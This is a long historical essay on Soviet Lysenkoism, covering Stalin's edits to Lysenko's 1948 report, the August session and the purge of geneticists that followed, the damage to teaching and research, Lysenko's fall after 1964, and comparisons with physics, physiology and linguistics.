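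Stalin returned the draft on the night of 27 July and spent about an hour explaining his changes to Lysenko and Malenkov. Two Russian historians, Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov, later found the manuscript in the Party archives, and Medvedev summarises their findings. Stalin had gone through all 49 pages. He struck "Soviet" from the title and removed a whole section on the false foundations of "bourgeois" biology. Beside Lysenko's claim in that section that all science belongs to one class or another, he wrote "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He also changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics" and a "bourgeois" world view to an "idealist" one. In Soviet philosophy an idealist was someone who put mind or spirit before matter, so the charge against geneticists was now an error in reasoning, whatever their social class.

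Stalin also added to the report. It already praised Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who had argued that acquired traits pass to offspring. Stalin inserted a sentence saying that Lamarck's followers had been closer to the truth than Weismann's in the disputes of the early twentieth century. The sentence appears under Lysenko's name in *The Science of Biology Today* (1948), an American edition of the report, with no sign that someone else had written it.

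Stalin's edits do not fit well with the most common interpretation of the campaign, that it was meant to create a separate Marxist or Soviet science and suppress the international kind. Roll-Hansen concludes from the edits that Stalin cared whether scientific claims were valid in general, regardless of anyone's politics. The published report was still political, however. It kept a section titled "Two Worlds—Two Ideologies in Biology" and set a new Soviet biology against reactionary biology abroad. Other officials also kept using "bourgeois", the word Stalin had crossed out. In the preamble to its resolution of 26 August, translated in *Party Control of Science* (1948), the Academy of Sciences' governing Presidium admitted that it had failed to fight a "reactionary bourgeois movement" and had supported "formal-genetic pseudo-science". The phrase "bourgeois pseudoscience" is therefore a fair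 summary of what officials wrote about genetics that month, though not of what Stalin approved.

Stalin endorsed Lysenko's biology as true everywhere, so a good experiment in any country could show that it was false. If he had endorsed it as the science of one class, Soviet officials could have accepted that genetics worked in Iowa and still rejected it at home, and foreign harvests would not have been evidence against their position. The government invited comparison with foreign results by distributing the session's proceedings abroad in English and German. A modern official assessment also resembles a doctrine imposed as fact about plants more closely than one imposed as the workers' point of view.

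### The session of 31 July to 7 August

Lysenko opened the session on a Saturday evening in front of about 700 researchers, agronomists, farm specialists and economists. Since he was giving the report, he asked the academy to choose another chairman and proposed Pavel Lobanov, a deputy minister of agriculture. Lobanov suggested a single agenda item, the situation in biological science, and nobody objected.

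The biologists who came to disagree may have thought they were allowed to. In *Игры сталинской демократии* (1997) ("Games of Stalinist Democracy"), Kojevnikov describes "discussion" as a ritual that officials had carried over from Party meetings into science. The usual ranks did not apply during a discussion, and juniors were expected to criticise their superiors. A year earlier Andrei Zhdanov had told a meeting of philosophers to find fault with a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, the head of the Party's propaganda department. He did not tell them what was wrong with it, and almost 50 of them spoke. Kojevnikov argues that the results of such discussions were not fixed in advance and depended on how well each side played. That may have been true of biology until the spring of 1948, but Stalin had corrected the main report before the session, which makes it hard to believe that the result was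 still open.

Eight of the 56 speakers in the debate defended genetics. They were at a disadvantage because, according to the official record, thirteen supporters of Lysenko spoke before the first of them, the geneticist Iosif Rapoport, and six of the others had to wait for the last two sittings. Rapoport described his work on producing mutations with chemicals, which he expected to speed up breeding, and predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes were. Boris Zavadovskii reminded the audience that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. Zhukovsky, the botanist who had doubted the tomato graft, invited Lysenko to write a textbook and promised to accept his method if it worked in practice. The eight wanted both schools to continue, and none asked for a ban on Lysenko's research, but most of the other 48 speakers answered with abuse.

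*Pravda* printed Lysenko's report on 4 August, during the session. Borinskaya and colleagues write that some participants had believed until then that the Party would not rule on a scientific question. Lysenko ended the doubt in his closing speech, translated in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). He said that someone had sent a note asking what the Central Committee thought of his report, and answered that it "has examined my report and approved it". The audience rose to applaud. According to Medvedev, the Central Committee had not approved the report, and Stalin had told Lysenko on 27 July to say that it had.

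By the time of the announcement, all eight defenders had spoken, and the official stenographers had taken down every word. Medvedev does not say when in the session Stalin wanted the announcement made, so it is unclear whether anyone planned this as a trap. Either way, it left the defenders on record supporting an opinion that had been permissible on Tuesday but was a breach of Party discipline by the weekend.

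Lysenko used the rest of the speech to attack the idea of chance. He complained that geneticists had turned biology into "bare statistics" by treating mutations, and the chromosomes an offspring received, as matters of chance. He joked at the expense of Vasilii Nemchinov, a statistician who had defended genetics, and told the audience that science was the enemy of chance. The quarrel over Ermolaeva's peas had also concerned the role of chance. Field trials depend on the mathematics of chance too, so a biologist who took Lysenko at his word would have had no way to find out whether vernalization worked.

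Lysenko cited trial results when they went against his opponents. Geneticists had doubled the chromosomes of kok-saghyz, a dandelion grown for rubber. Lysenko pointed out that three years of state variety tests had shown the new plant to be no better than the ordinary one, and he said farms should keep testing it before anyone drew a conclusion. This was sensible advice, much the same as four plant scientists had given about vernalization in 1929.

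Three of the eight recanted before the session closed: Zhukovsky, Sos Alikhanian and Ilya Poliakov. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist, wrote to *Pravda* that he had defended his views as long as the Party recognised both schools, but that as a Party member he could not keep to a position the Central Committee had found mistaken. He did not claim that any experiment had changed his mind. Only Rapoport never admitted a mistake. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

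### What the August orders took away

The session's final resolution called it intolerable that opponents of Michurin's biology controlled important areas of research, according to Osipyan (2013), a botanist writing on the history of biology in Armenia. The Central Committee's staff began replacing the heads of leading universities and colleges on 9 August. On 23 August, an order went to every university from the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, who had been present on 31 May when Stalin said that only the Party's opinion counted. On 26 August, the Academy of Sciences passed its own resolution, whose 12 clauses appear in *Michurinist Biology* (1948).

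The table sorts the measures in both documents, together with the destruction of books and living material that followed.

| Target | What officials ordered or did | What geneticists lost |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | The academy replaced the head of its biology division and an institute director (clauses 1 and 2) and began a review of all biology staff (clause 8). Kaftanov ordered dismissals at universities. | Control over staff, rooms and money |
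| Laboratories | The academy closed three (clause 3). | The ability to test |
| Research plans | The academy rewrote its plans for 1948–50 to develop Michurinist biology (clause 4). Kaftanov told universities to restructure their research. | The ability to test |
| Training | The academy revised its training of graduate students (clause 11). Universities changed dissertation topics. | Future researchers |
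| Journals and books | The academy removed supporters of genetics from the boards of biology journals (clause 6) and revised its publishing plans (clause 9). | The ability to publish |
| Textbooks | Officials withdrew and destroyed several, including two on Darwinism. | The ability to teach |
| Breeding stocks | Institutions destroyed mutant strains and other genetic material. | The ability to repeat earlier experiments |

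The Presidium used the four remaining clauses to promote the new doctrine. It commissioned a scientific biography of Michurin and philosophical works against genetics, scheduled another conference for October, and arranged to print the proceedings of its meeting.

The Presidium decided who ran each institute, what the staff worked on and who edited the journals, so it could stop genetics with ordinary management decisions. It didn't need to forbid experiments on heredity or make it an offence to believe in genes, and none of the 12 clauses does either. When the state is the only employer, it can achieve a ban on independent research by withdrawing funding, even though the two can look like different threats.

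Closing the laboratories did the most direct damage to testing. Nikolai Dubinin's laboratory studied cytogenetics, the part of genetics that deals with chromosomes, and a second studied plant cells. Checking Lysenko's claim that durum wheat could turn into bread wheat required growing plants from seed of known origin and counting their chromosomes under a microscope, which is the kind of work these laboratories existed to do. The Presidium justified closing Dubinin's laboratory by citing its "anti-scientific positions" and several years without useful results, but did not mention any experiment that the laboratory had got wrong.

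The loss of the mutant strains was harder to reverse. A strain is a line of flies or plants with known hereditary traits, which someone has to keep breeding. If the line dies out, a written description can't bring it back. Geneticists who couldn't publish could still write up their results and keep the manuscript, but without strains they had no new results to write up.

The Presidium closed off publication less obviously, by removing editors and filling the editorial boards with people who would refuse papers on genetics. No clause told journals to refuse such papers. The Presidium also gave the publishing council a month to make room for Michurinist work.

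### The dismissals

Kaftanov told universities to dismiss everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and had failed to educate students in the Michurinist spirit. In the autumn of 1948 alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, including 66 professors. Borinskaya and colleagues take these figures from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He put the total number of people dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership at several thousand. Another estimate is about 300 geneticists. The totals differ so much partly because Strunnikov's includes people who kept a job at a lower rank, and probably many people who were not geneticists.

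In 2022 Moscow State University put up a plaque naming 22 members of its biology faculty who were dismissed or had to leave in 1948, according to a 2023 report on the memorial. Prezent took over the faculty and also became head of the Darwinism department in Leningrad. The Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow dismissed Petr Konstantinov, the breeder whose variety-plot trials had contradicted Lysenko's claims about vernalization, and Lysenko then became its head of genetics and breeding. In the Siberian city of Tomsk, more than 50 people lost their positions. Three biologists killed themselves, including the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, who had publicly criticised Lysenko in November 1947.

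The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people than the universities. Sergei Vavilov declared that Lysenko was right and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology," and in return the leadership let him carry out the purge himself. "Everything is so sad and shameful," he wrote in his diary. Time's *Dear Teacher* made the purge sound even harsher to American readers than it was, reporting that the academy had purged two famous members, Leon Orbeli and Ivan Schmalhausen. The resolution removed them from their posts but did not expel them.

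Beresten and Sukhomlyn (2026), two Ukrainian historians, found that Party bodies had begun to dismantle centres of genetics research in 1947, the year before the August session, in response to the difficulties of rebuilding agriculture after the war. The arrests of the 1930s had already removed many of Lysenko's strongest critics. But as late as February 1948, biologists could still criticise him at the country's leading university and keep their students and laboratories. The August orders were the decisive step because they ended that within weeks.

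### What did the officials judge?

The session was supposed to judge a theory of heredity, and the resolutions that followed declared the theory correct, giving its usefulness to farming as the main reason. The Presidium wrote that Michurinist biology had made an outstanding contribution to agriculture, while geneticists had occupied themselves with "fruitless experiments". Yet the session did not compare any of Lysenko's farm methods with the alternatives. On the second day the participants visited his experimental station and saw branched wheat growing. Lysenko had promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. However impressive the plants looked in early August, they could not show what the harvest would be, and the poor results of 1947 were in a private letter to Stalin. By approving the theory, the resolutions also officially endorsed Lysenko's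 farm methods without any test of them.

Officials judged individuals by what they had said and whose side they had taken. Kaftanov's order targeted those who had fought Michurinists, and an agronomist with poor results had nothing to fear from it. Recanting did not reliably save anyone, since Zhebrak lost his post at the Timiryazev Academy despite his letter. Keeping quiet or saying the right things worked better. Pavel Lukianenko, who had studied under Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the session that he owed his work to Michurinist biology. Borinskaya and colleagues write that other leading breeders also kept using Vavilov's methods while pretending to follow Lysenko's. Their successes were then officially recorded as evidence for Lysenko's theory.

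## What did the ban on genetics cost, and what ended it?

The ban's clearest harm was that a generation of biologists learned little or no genetics. Lysenko's farm schemes also wasted land and labour, although the total is hard to establish. He did not cause the Soviet famines, which popular accounts often blame on him. Some breeders and teachers kept using genetics under another name. By 1955 more than 300 scientists had told the leadership that Lysenko was doing harm, but he kept the government's protection until Khrushchev fell in October 1964. Outsiders could inspect his farm only after that, and many people who owed their careers to him stayed in their posts for years.

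### The famines

Two famines struck the Soviet Union during Lysenko's career, both before the ban. During the first, in 1932–1933, he was running a laboratory in Odessa and had no authority over other biologists. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov attribute that famine to forced collectivization, crash industrialization, militarization and a drought in the south. Borinskaya and colleagues add the government's seizures of grain. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, the famine helped make Lysenko's career because it led the government to spend heavily on agricultural science, and the new institutes were so short of qualified staff that a young agronomist could rise quickly.

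Vernalization could have done at most a little harm in those years. Even in 1934, a year after the famine, farms used it on only about a million of the country's roughly 130 million hectares of crops. If it had killed every treated plant, the loss would have been less than 1% of the sown area.

By the time famine returned after the war, Lysenko was president of the Lenin Academy and had far more influence. But the war had stripped the farms of men, horses and machinery, and a severe drought followed in 1946. These losses and the drought are enough to explain the shortage, though better advice from the academy might have saved some grain. The Soviet Union had no comparable famine after 1948, when Lysenko's power was greatest.

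### Branched wheat and oak trees

Lysenko's schemes did damage farming in less dramatic ways. Aleksandrov lists about ten such schemes, including branched wheat, sowing winter wheat into unploughed stubble in Siberia, and spreading a fertiliser mixture that Lysenko said fed soil microbes rather than the plants.

Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow branched wheat commercially had failed, but he promised to succeed within two or three years by "retraining" the plant. His target of 15,000 kilograms per hectare was about 20 times the usual yield and more than seven times the 2,000 that farms reached in exceptionally good conditions.

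An impressive ear of wheat is poor evidence for such a promise, because yield also depends on how many ears the ground can support. A yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare is 1.5 kilograms per square metre, or 37,500 grains if each weighs 40 milligrams. A field with 300 ears per square metre would need an average of 125 grains per ear. If the plants are so bulky that only 50 ears fit in the same space, each ear would need an average of 750.

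Despite the poor harvests of 1947, Stavropol put up a sculpture of Stalin and Lysenko in 1952, with Stalin holding a head of branched wheat. The city demolished it in 1961. The main harm from branched wheat may have been political, because it gave Stalin a reason to keep backing Lysenko when most biologists were criticising him.

The oak plantations put Lysenko's ideas about species into practice. In the late 1940s the government began planting long belts of forest across the steppe to shelter fields from dry winds. Foresters normally space young trees so that each has enough water and light. Lysenko told them to sow acorns in tight clusters because he expected the seedlings to hold off weeds together. If he was wrong, the seedlings in each cluster would compete for water, which is scarce on the steppe.

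In 1952, three scientists, including the botanist Vladimir Sukachev, criticised Lysenko's forestry advice in letters to senior Party bodies. Rychkov (2021) describes the letters in *К Вам одному я и обращаюсь со своей болью* ("To You Alone I Turn with My Pain"), a study of what scientists wrote to Soviet leaders in the 1950s. The scientists objected to Lysenko's denial of competition within a species and complained that any approach other than his was forbidden. The second complaint directly describes displacement. Drought kills young trees on the steppe however people plant them, so measuring the damage would require comparing oaks grown in rows and in clusters side by side on the same ground, not just counting dead ones. Foresters who could use only one method could not make that comparison.

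### What geneticists and their students lost

In February 1965 *Pravda* published an official statement of the losses, written by Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences. Parisi (1966) translates the main passages in a review titled *Genetics in the Soviet Union*. Keldysh wrote that Lysenko's monopoly had considerably delayed high-yielding hybrid maize and the use of polyploids (plants with extra sets of chromosomes), and that the rejection of genetics had also affected medicine.

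Hybrid maize is the strongest of these examples. Breeders first inbreed separate lines of maize for several generations, which makes the plants weak but uniform. They then cross two lines, and the offspring yield much more than either parent. The advantage fades in the next generation, so breeders have to maintain the parent lines and repeat the cross every year. Such work is hard to organise in a country whose official biology denies the theory behind it. Time's *Genetics*, a news report on Lysenko's defeat, calls hybrid maize the most conspicuous practical triumph of orthodox genetics. Khrushchev protected Lysenko even though, as the report notes, he greatly admired hybrid maize.

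The case for polyploids is weaker. Geneticists at Leningrad University bred a rye with four sets of chromosomes instead of two, and it went to 46 farms for trials in 1969. According to *Научная дисциплина в условиях политического перелома* ("A Scientific Discipline at a Political Turning Point"), the historian Shalimov's study of the recovery, the university had yield figures from 14 of the farms, which averaged 2,400 kilograms per hectare. An earlier form of the rye had yielded 3,000 to 4,000 on well-tended plots. Farm managers praised the new variety, and it may well have been better than ordinary rye, but these figures don't prove it. The average leaves out 32 farms, and the university's summary does not compare the rye with an ordinary variety in neighbouring fields. Lysenko's questionnaires had the same two faults.

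Keldysh was hardly neutral. He had signed the scientists' letter against Lysenko in 1955, and by 1965 the new leaders wanted to blame the previous ones for the state of farming. But he also wrote that eminent scientists still saw value in Lysenko's early theory that plants develop in stages. He did not put a figure on the losses, which would have meant estimating what Soviet breeders could have achieved with the same poor equipment but no ban.

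The damage to teaching is easier to document. In November 1965 the ministry responsible for universities reviewed biology courses in Russia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. According to Shalimov, it found that genetics teaching at many universities was out of date, and that at most of them staff from other departments taught it because there were no specialists. Modern textbooks were also lacking. Someone who began a biology degree at 18 in the autumn of 1948 was 35 by then, old enough to run a laboratory or teach. The universities could not rebuild quickly because the people who should have taught the next generation had not learned genetics themselves.

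The ban also affected research outside genetics. In 1950 Soviet academies held similar sessions on physiology, cytology (the study of cells) and microbiology. Borinskaya and colleagues write that speakers there praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have seen cells form out of unstructured living matter, and Gevork Boshian, who claimed to have turned viruses into bacteria. In 1952 the leaders of Soviet Ukraine complained to Stalin about the agricultural institutes under Lysenko's academy. They said the institutes were relying mostly on prewar research, and that Lysenko took little interest in any question he had not raised himself. These were senior Party officials with no obvious reason to defend geneticists, though the war must account for part of the stagnation they described.

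### Genetics under other names

A complete ban would have done more damage. Pavel Lukianenko, the wheat breeder who credited Michurin at the 1948 session, later developed high-yielding semi-dwarf wheat while Lysenko was still in power. Its short stems can carry a heavy ear without falling over. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take his success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less comprehensive than historians used to think.

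Breeders had an advantage over other geneticists because they could cross two plants and select the best offspring without mentioning genes. Officials who wanted more wheat also had little reason to question a breeder who was producing it. Researchers who wanted to find out what a gene was had neither protection.

Teaching could be disguised too. Vasilii Fedorov, who worked in Leningrad University's genetics department from 1949, explained the basics of classical genetics in lectures that were officially devoted to criticising it. A lecturer who sincerely rejected genetics could have given a course with the same title, so an inspector could not have told from the timetable which students were learning the subject.

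From 1956 geneticists also found shelter in the Academy of Sciences' physics institutes, which set up genetics laboratories. Nuclear research was so important to the military that officials had once abandoned a planned session to condemn quantum physics and relativity. Their military importance let physics institutes take in geneticists whom biology institutes would have turned away. The academy also founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, in Siberia, far from the biologists who ran Moscow's institutes. *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, a history of its founding, nevertheless dates the end of Lysenko's supporters' dominance in biology to 1965.

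This hidden work preserved skills and some research, but it did little to correct the official doctrine, which got the credit for the breeders' successes.

### Thirteen years of complaints

Lysenko's position began to weaken while Stalin was still alive. In 1951 the Party expelled his ally Prezent. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, the botanical journal *Botanicheskii zhurnal* published an attack on Lysenko's theory of species. Its author, Nikolai Turbin, was the first critic allowed into print, though he had gained from the purge by taking over a dismissed geneticist's department in 1948.

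According to the memoirs of Yuri Zhdanov, the official who had criticised Lysenko in 1948 and then recanted, Stalin went further in the summer of 1952. He told Malenkov to end Lysenko's monopoly, bring opponents onto the Lenin Academy's governing board and set up a Central Committee commission on agricultural science. Malenkov set up the commission but included Lysenko and several of his supporters. The commission produced only a vague draft resolution about closing the gap between agricultural science and the needs of production.

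After Stalin died in March 1953, scientists sent the new leaders dozens of letters. Aleksei Emme's came with a 114-page report on the state of biology. Another scientist complained to Khrushchev that he had already written about ten times and suspected that nobody had passed the letters on. Complaining could be dangerous. Rychkov quotes a biologist who had appealed earlier. A Party official summoned him and asked whether he meant to repent, and he said no. A few days later an officer from Beria's ministry collected his personnel file from the geological office where he worked, and he lost his job.

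In 1955 three biologists, one of them Aleksandrov, wrote a 21-page letter and collected signatures for it. It went to the Central Committee in October. More than 300 scientists signed, including leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes and the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, all three of whom later won the Nobel Prize. The government could not replace the people who designed its bombs as easily as it could dismiss a geneticist.

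Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. An education official, Vsevolod Stoletov, suggested a broad scientific discussion, which he expected Lysenko's side to win as it had in 1948. This time nobody announced a verdict from the Central Committee, and the discussion increased support for the letter. Lysenko gave up the presidency of the Lenin Academy in 1956.

Lysenko soon recovered much of his influence. Khrushchev kept him as a personal adviser on farming and, as *Time* reported, raised him step by step as his own power grew. *Botanicheskii zhurnal* had meanwhile become the main outlet for criticism of Lysenko. Parisi writes that the authorities replaced its editors with people who followed Lysenko's line. The authorities had used the same method on a larger scale in August 1948. They used it again even though Khrushchev had since denounced Stalin's rule and scientists had better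 evidence, including the structure of DNA, discovered in 1953.

The Soviet press began criticizing Lysenko within weeks of Khrushchev's fall in October 1964. On 22 November *Pravda* blamed the backwardness of Soviet genetics on Stalin's personality cult and the bureaucratization of science. Two days later a leading cultural newspaper printed a round table in which biologists called for free discussion. The critics had been right for decades. They could now publish because Khrushchev was no longer in power to protect Lysenko, not because any experiment that autumn had changed minds about heredity.

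### The inquiry at Gorki Leninskie

In 1965 the Academy of Sciences sent a commission, headed by the agricultural economist Aleksandr Tulupnikov, to Lysenko's experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow. Lysenko had shown branched wheat to delegates there in 1948. The commission's most important task was to check a claim about butterfat, the fat in milk.

Jersey cattle are small and give rich milk. Lysenko had crossed Jersey bulls with larger cows that gave more milk with less fat in it. He said that the crossbred bulls would pass on the rich milk to their descendants undiminished, and other farms bought them for breeding. Mendelian genetics predicts something else. Many genes affect butterfat, and each further cross with ordinary cows halves the Jersey share of a calf's ancestry. Suppose that ordinary cows give milk with 3.6% fat and Jerseys 5.6%. After n generations of crossing with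 ordinary cattle, the expected figure is

3.6 + 2 × (½)ⁿ.

That gives 4.6% for the first generation, 4.1% for the second and 3.85% for the third. If Lysenko was right, the figure should stay near 4.6%.

Testing the milk could not settle Lysenko's claim, because a farm that sells or slaughters its worst cows will raise its average butterfat whether or not his theory of heredity is right. The commission therefore needed the herd's breeding and milk records, including those of animals no longer in the herd. It concluded that the records did not support his claim and that the milk yield per cow had fallen. The fall in yield mattered as much, because a farm with richer milk can still produce less butter if its cows give less milk.

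The commission also examined the farm's crops. These were harder to judge, because a showpiece farm with plenty of fertiliser and machinery should harvest more than its neighbours whether or not its director is right about genes.

A competent livestock specialist could have done the same work ten years earlier with the same kind of records. But Lysenko controlled the farm, and only somebody with power over him could have made him release its records. Stalin's commission of 1952 might have done so if Lysenko had not been a member. Later, an official who ordered an inspection would have been challenging Khrushchev, who led the country and considered himself an expert on farming.

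The inquiry did not cause Lysenko's removal. Parisi thinks the leadership had already decided in late 1964 to remove him and spent the following months preparing for it. The new government also stood to benefit from an unfavourable result. Even so, the commission's evidence deserves more trust than the verdict of 1948, because it rested on the farm's own figures, which Lysenko's staff had compiled when they had strong reason to make him look good.

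### The people who stayed

In July 1965 the Academy of Sciences launched a journal called *Genetika*. The first issue opened with a full-page portrait of Mendel and reprinted two articles by Nikolai Vavilov. The journal's editors included Zhukovsky and Alikhanian, two of the geneticists who had recanted in 1948. The board included Rapoport, who had refused to recant, and Mikhail Lobashev, who had lost his department in Leningrad. It also included Turbin, who had taken over that department, and Stoletov, who had replaced the dismissed statistician Nemchinov as head of the Timiryazev Academy.

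Stoletov was also the Russian republic's minister of higher education from 1959 to 1972, so a man whom the purge had promoted was in charge of the universities when they began to restore genetics. But he also helped a young Leningrad geneticist get permission to work in the United States in 1967. The Lenin Academy changed less. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, became its president in February 1965 and stayed until 1978. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko's supporters also continued to run departments, faculties and even several universities, where they trained new followers.

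Historians disagree about how fast genetics recovered. Some describe rapid growth after 1964, especially in Novosibirsk, while others say that old appointments and poor equipment held it back for decades. Shalimov finds evidence of both. He argues that the break with Lysenkoism was partly a formality, made while the Party was tightening its control over intellectual life. In December 1964 the Academy of Sciences asked for a list of 25 to 30 young specialists to train abroad, but ten months later Keldysh complained that he saw no sign of this happening. In 1968 the authorities stopped the Leningrad geneticist Ilya Zakharov-Gezekhus from attending a congress in Tokyo, although he was already on the programme. Such restrictions also affected physicists and chemists, so Lysenko was not to blame for all of the delay.

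Writing about the affair became difficult again. In December 1968 a Moscow publisher had approval for a biography of Vavilov that described Lysenko's part in his downfall. *Lysenkoites raise their heads* (1969), a report in the underground bulletin *Chronicle of Current Events*, says the publisher destroyed the whole edition after somebody in authority telephoned. Zhores Medvedev, who worked at a medical research institute near Moscow, published his history of the affair in New York in 1969. The letter of 1955 stayed out of print in the Soviet Union until January 1989, when *Pravda* published it with cuts.

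## Was state backing enough to cause it?

State backing alone did not produce a disaster like the one in genetics. Between 1947 and 1951 the Soviet leadership intervened in several other fields, and in linguistics it rejected the Soviet doctrine and restored the theory used elsewhere. Geneticists also kept working in some allied countries whose governments had adopted Lysenko's biology. The damage was worst where one patron controlled the posts and journals, the government urgently wanted results, failures were slow to appear and easy to hide, and critics risked prison. These conditions usually occurred together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

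### The physics conference that never met

*Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov, 1998) warns against generalising from Lysenko. The Party claimed five great ideological successes in scholarship: philosophy in 1947, biology in 1948, linguistics and physiology in 1950, and political economy in 1951. Critics of the Soviet system singled out biology because it had failed so scandalously. Dozens of smaller disputes in other fields had mixed effects or none. A historian who studies only biology can't tell which of its features caused the disaster and which it shared with fields that came through fairly well.

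Some Marxist philosophers objected to quantum mechanics and relativity as strongly as to genes. In November 1948, three months after the Lenin Academy's session, Kaftanov's ministry drafted a letter asking the Central Committee for a conference on physicists' failure to criticise idealism. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, who was also to sign the letter, added a phrase giving the Academy of Sciences a part in the meeting. He probably wanted to stop anyone from settling the matter without the academy, as Lysenko had done with genetics in August.

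Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, uses archival records to reconstruct the preparations for a physics conference planned for March 1949. Over three months, the organising committee held 41 long sessions to review the speeches. Physicists from Moscow University, who resented the academy's control of journals and money, attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. By the middle of March, the committee had reserved a hall, printed invitations for some of the 600 participants and drafted a resolution. The draft accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West, and Yakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov of spreading the idealist side of physical theories. It also called for new editorial boards and more money for universities. The conference was due to open on 21 March but never took place.

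Kojevnikov thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory, although popular accounts describe it as a plan to ban quantum mechanics and relativity. He found that nobody on the committee had accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. This is only partly reassuring, because the orders of August 1948 had also worked mainly by changing who held posts and edited journals. But the university physicists were fighting over jobs and status, and unlike Lysenko, who had his own theory to replace genetics, they had no rival theory to replace quantum mechanics.

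### Did the bomb save physics?

The usual explanation for the cancellation is the atomic bomb. According to *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* (Pescali, 2017), the bomb project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, warned Beria that rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics would mean rejecting the bomb. Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the conference five days before it was due to open. Landau reportedly called the physicists' survival the first example of successful nuclear deterrence.

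This story came down by word of mouth, and its details vary. In a message to an online physics forum, Kowalski repeated a version that Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, had told another scientist. In that version, Beria himself suggested the purge, and Kurchatov talked him out of it.

Kojevnikov found no document that supports either version. He adds that Kurchatov had not yet shown that he could build a bomb, and that even in private nobody could safely argue that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. The surviving papers record a more ordinary postponement. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May as the new date, in a letter that lacked Sergei Vavilov's usual signature. A week later Shepilov, who by then ran the Party's propaganda department, told the Central Committee's Secretariat that the meeting was badly prepared and should be postponed, but suggested no new date. The Secretariat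 agreed. In October an official filed the papers with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the meeting. Kojevnikov suspects that Shepilov quietly arranged this, possibly with Vavilov's help.

Kaftanov's letter is evidence against the popular story, because a minister is unlikely to have proposed a new date in April if Stalin had cancelled the conference in March. But Stalin gave some instructions orally, as he did to Lysenko in July 1948, so he could have cancelled the conference without leaving a document. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, accepts the story.

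The bomb project may also have helped physicists without anyone mentioning it to Stalin. According to Kojevnikov, the committee did not criticize people who worked on it, although the draft resolution named Landau, who was doing calculations for the project. Before the first Soviet test, Time magazine wrote that the authorities had left physicists alone because they needed all of them for the bomb, but that this protection was ending.

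Once the bomb existed, physicists and mathematicians could use it openly as an argument. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) quotes Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who had been one of Kurchatov's deputies, telling a conference on the philosophy of science in October 1958 that nobody could declare one atomic bomb idealist and another materialist. He also defended genetics there, though it had nothing as convincing to show. No questionnaire could have hidden a bomb's failure to explode in front of Beria, whereas Lysenko could blame a failed wheat harvest on the weather or the farm and ask for another year.

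The Soviet leadership wanted grain about as urgently as it wanted the bomb, so the demand for results cannot by itself explain why genetics fared so much worse than physics. A better explanation is that failure would show sooner and more clearly in physics, though this explains physicists' confidence in 1958 more easily than a postponement in April 1949, before the bomb had been tested.

### Physiology, linguistics and cosmology

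Physiologists did have a public session, from 28 June to 4 July 1950, when the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences met to decide who were the true followers of Ivan Pavlov, the Nobel laureate known for his work on conditioned reflexes in dogs. Yuri Zhdanov, who had criticised Lysenko's monopoly two years before, was the main organiser. Kojevnikov writes that Zhdanov wanted to break the hold of Leon Orbeli, who had inherited Pavlov's most important institutes. Stalin approved, and advised Zhdanov by letter to gather Pavlov's supporters quietly and assign them roles before calling the meeting. Speakers attacked Orbeli and several others for straying from Pavlov, and the accused apologised. Pavlov's loyalists, led by Konstantin Bykov, then took over the field and replaced Orbeli's monopoly with their own.

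The Pavlov session had nearly everything the Lenin Academy's 1948 session had, including Stalin's support, a rehearsed attack and public confessions. But the winners imposed the work of Pavlov, a great experimenter, and other laboratories had already confirmed much of it. Physiology still suffered, because researchers could no longer correct Pavlov or pursue ideas he had not had, and in 1951 leading psychiatrists had to confess to similar errors. Unlike biologists, however, physiologists did not have to teach that the basic facts of their subject were false.

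In linguistics, the leadership reversed itself. Nikolai Marr, who died in 1934, had rejected the standard view that related languages descend from a common ancestor. He taught that languages start separate and merge as societies pass through the same stages, and he presented this theory as Marxist. His followers closely copied the August session. In October 1948 one of them gave a talk called "On the Situation in Linguistic Science", and during 1949 they forced opponents to recant while the ministry rewrote the curriculum.

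In April 1950, the leaders of Soviet Georgia introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian linguist who had openly opposed Marr. Stalin asked him to write an article, and *Pravda* printed it in May as the start of a debate. In June, Stalin published his own article rejecting Marr's theory. He complained that Marr's school had silenced its critics and wrote that no science could flourish without "a battle of opinions". Marr's leading followers lost their administrative posts. Viktor Vinogradov, whom they had pushed into resigning as a dean, became head of the new central institute.

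Less than two years after the session on biology, Stalin used much the same state apparatus to restore the internationally accepted theory in linguistics. Evidence played little part in this reversal. The linguist Chikobava happened to get an audience with Stalin, while others with the same objections had been writing confessions. For the next two years, linguists had to praise and apply Stalin's views on language.

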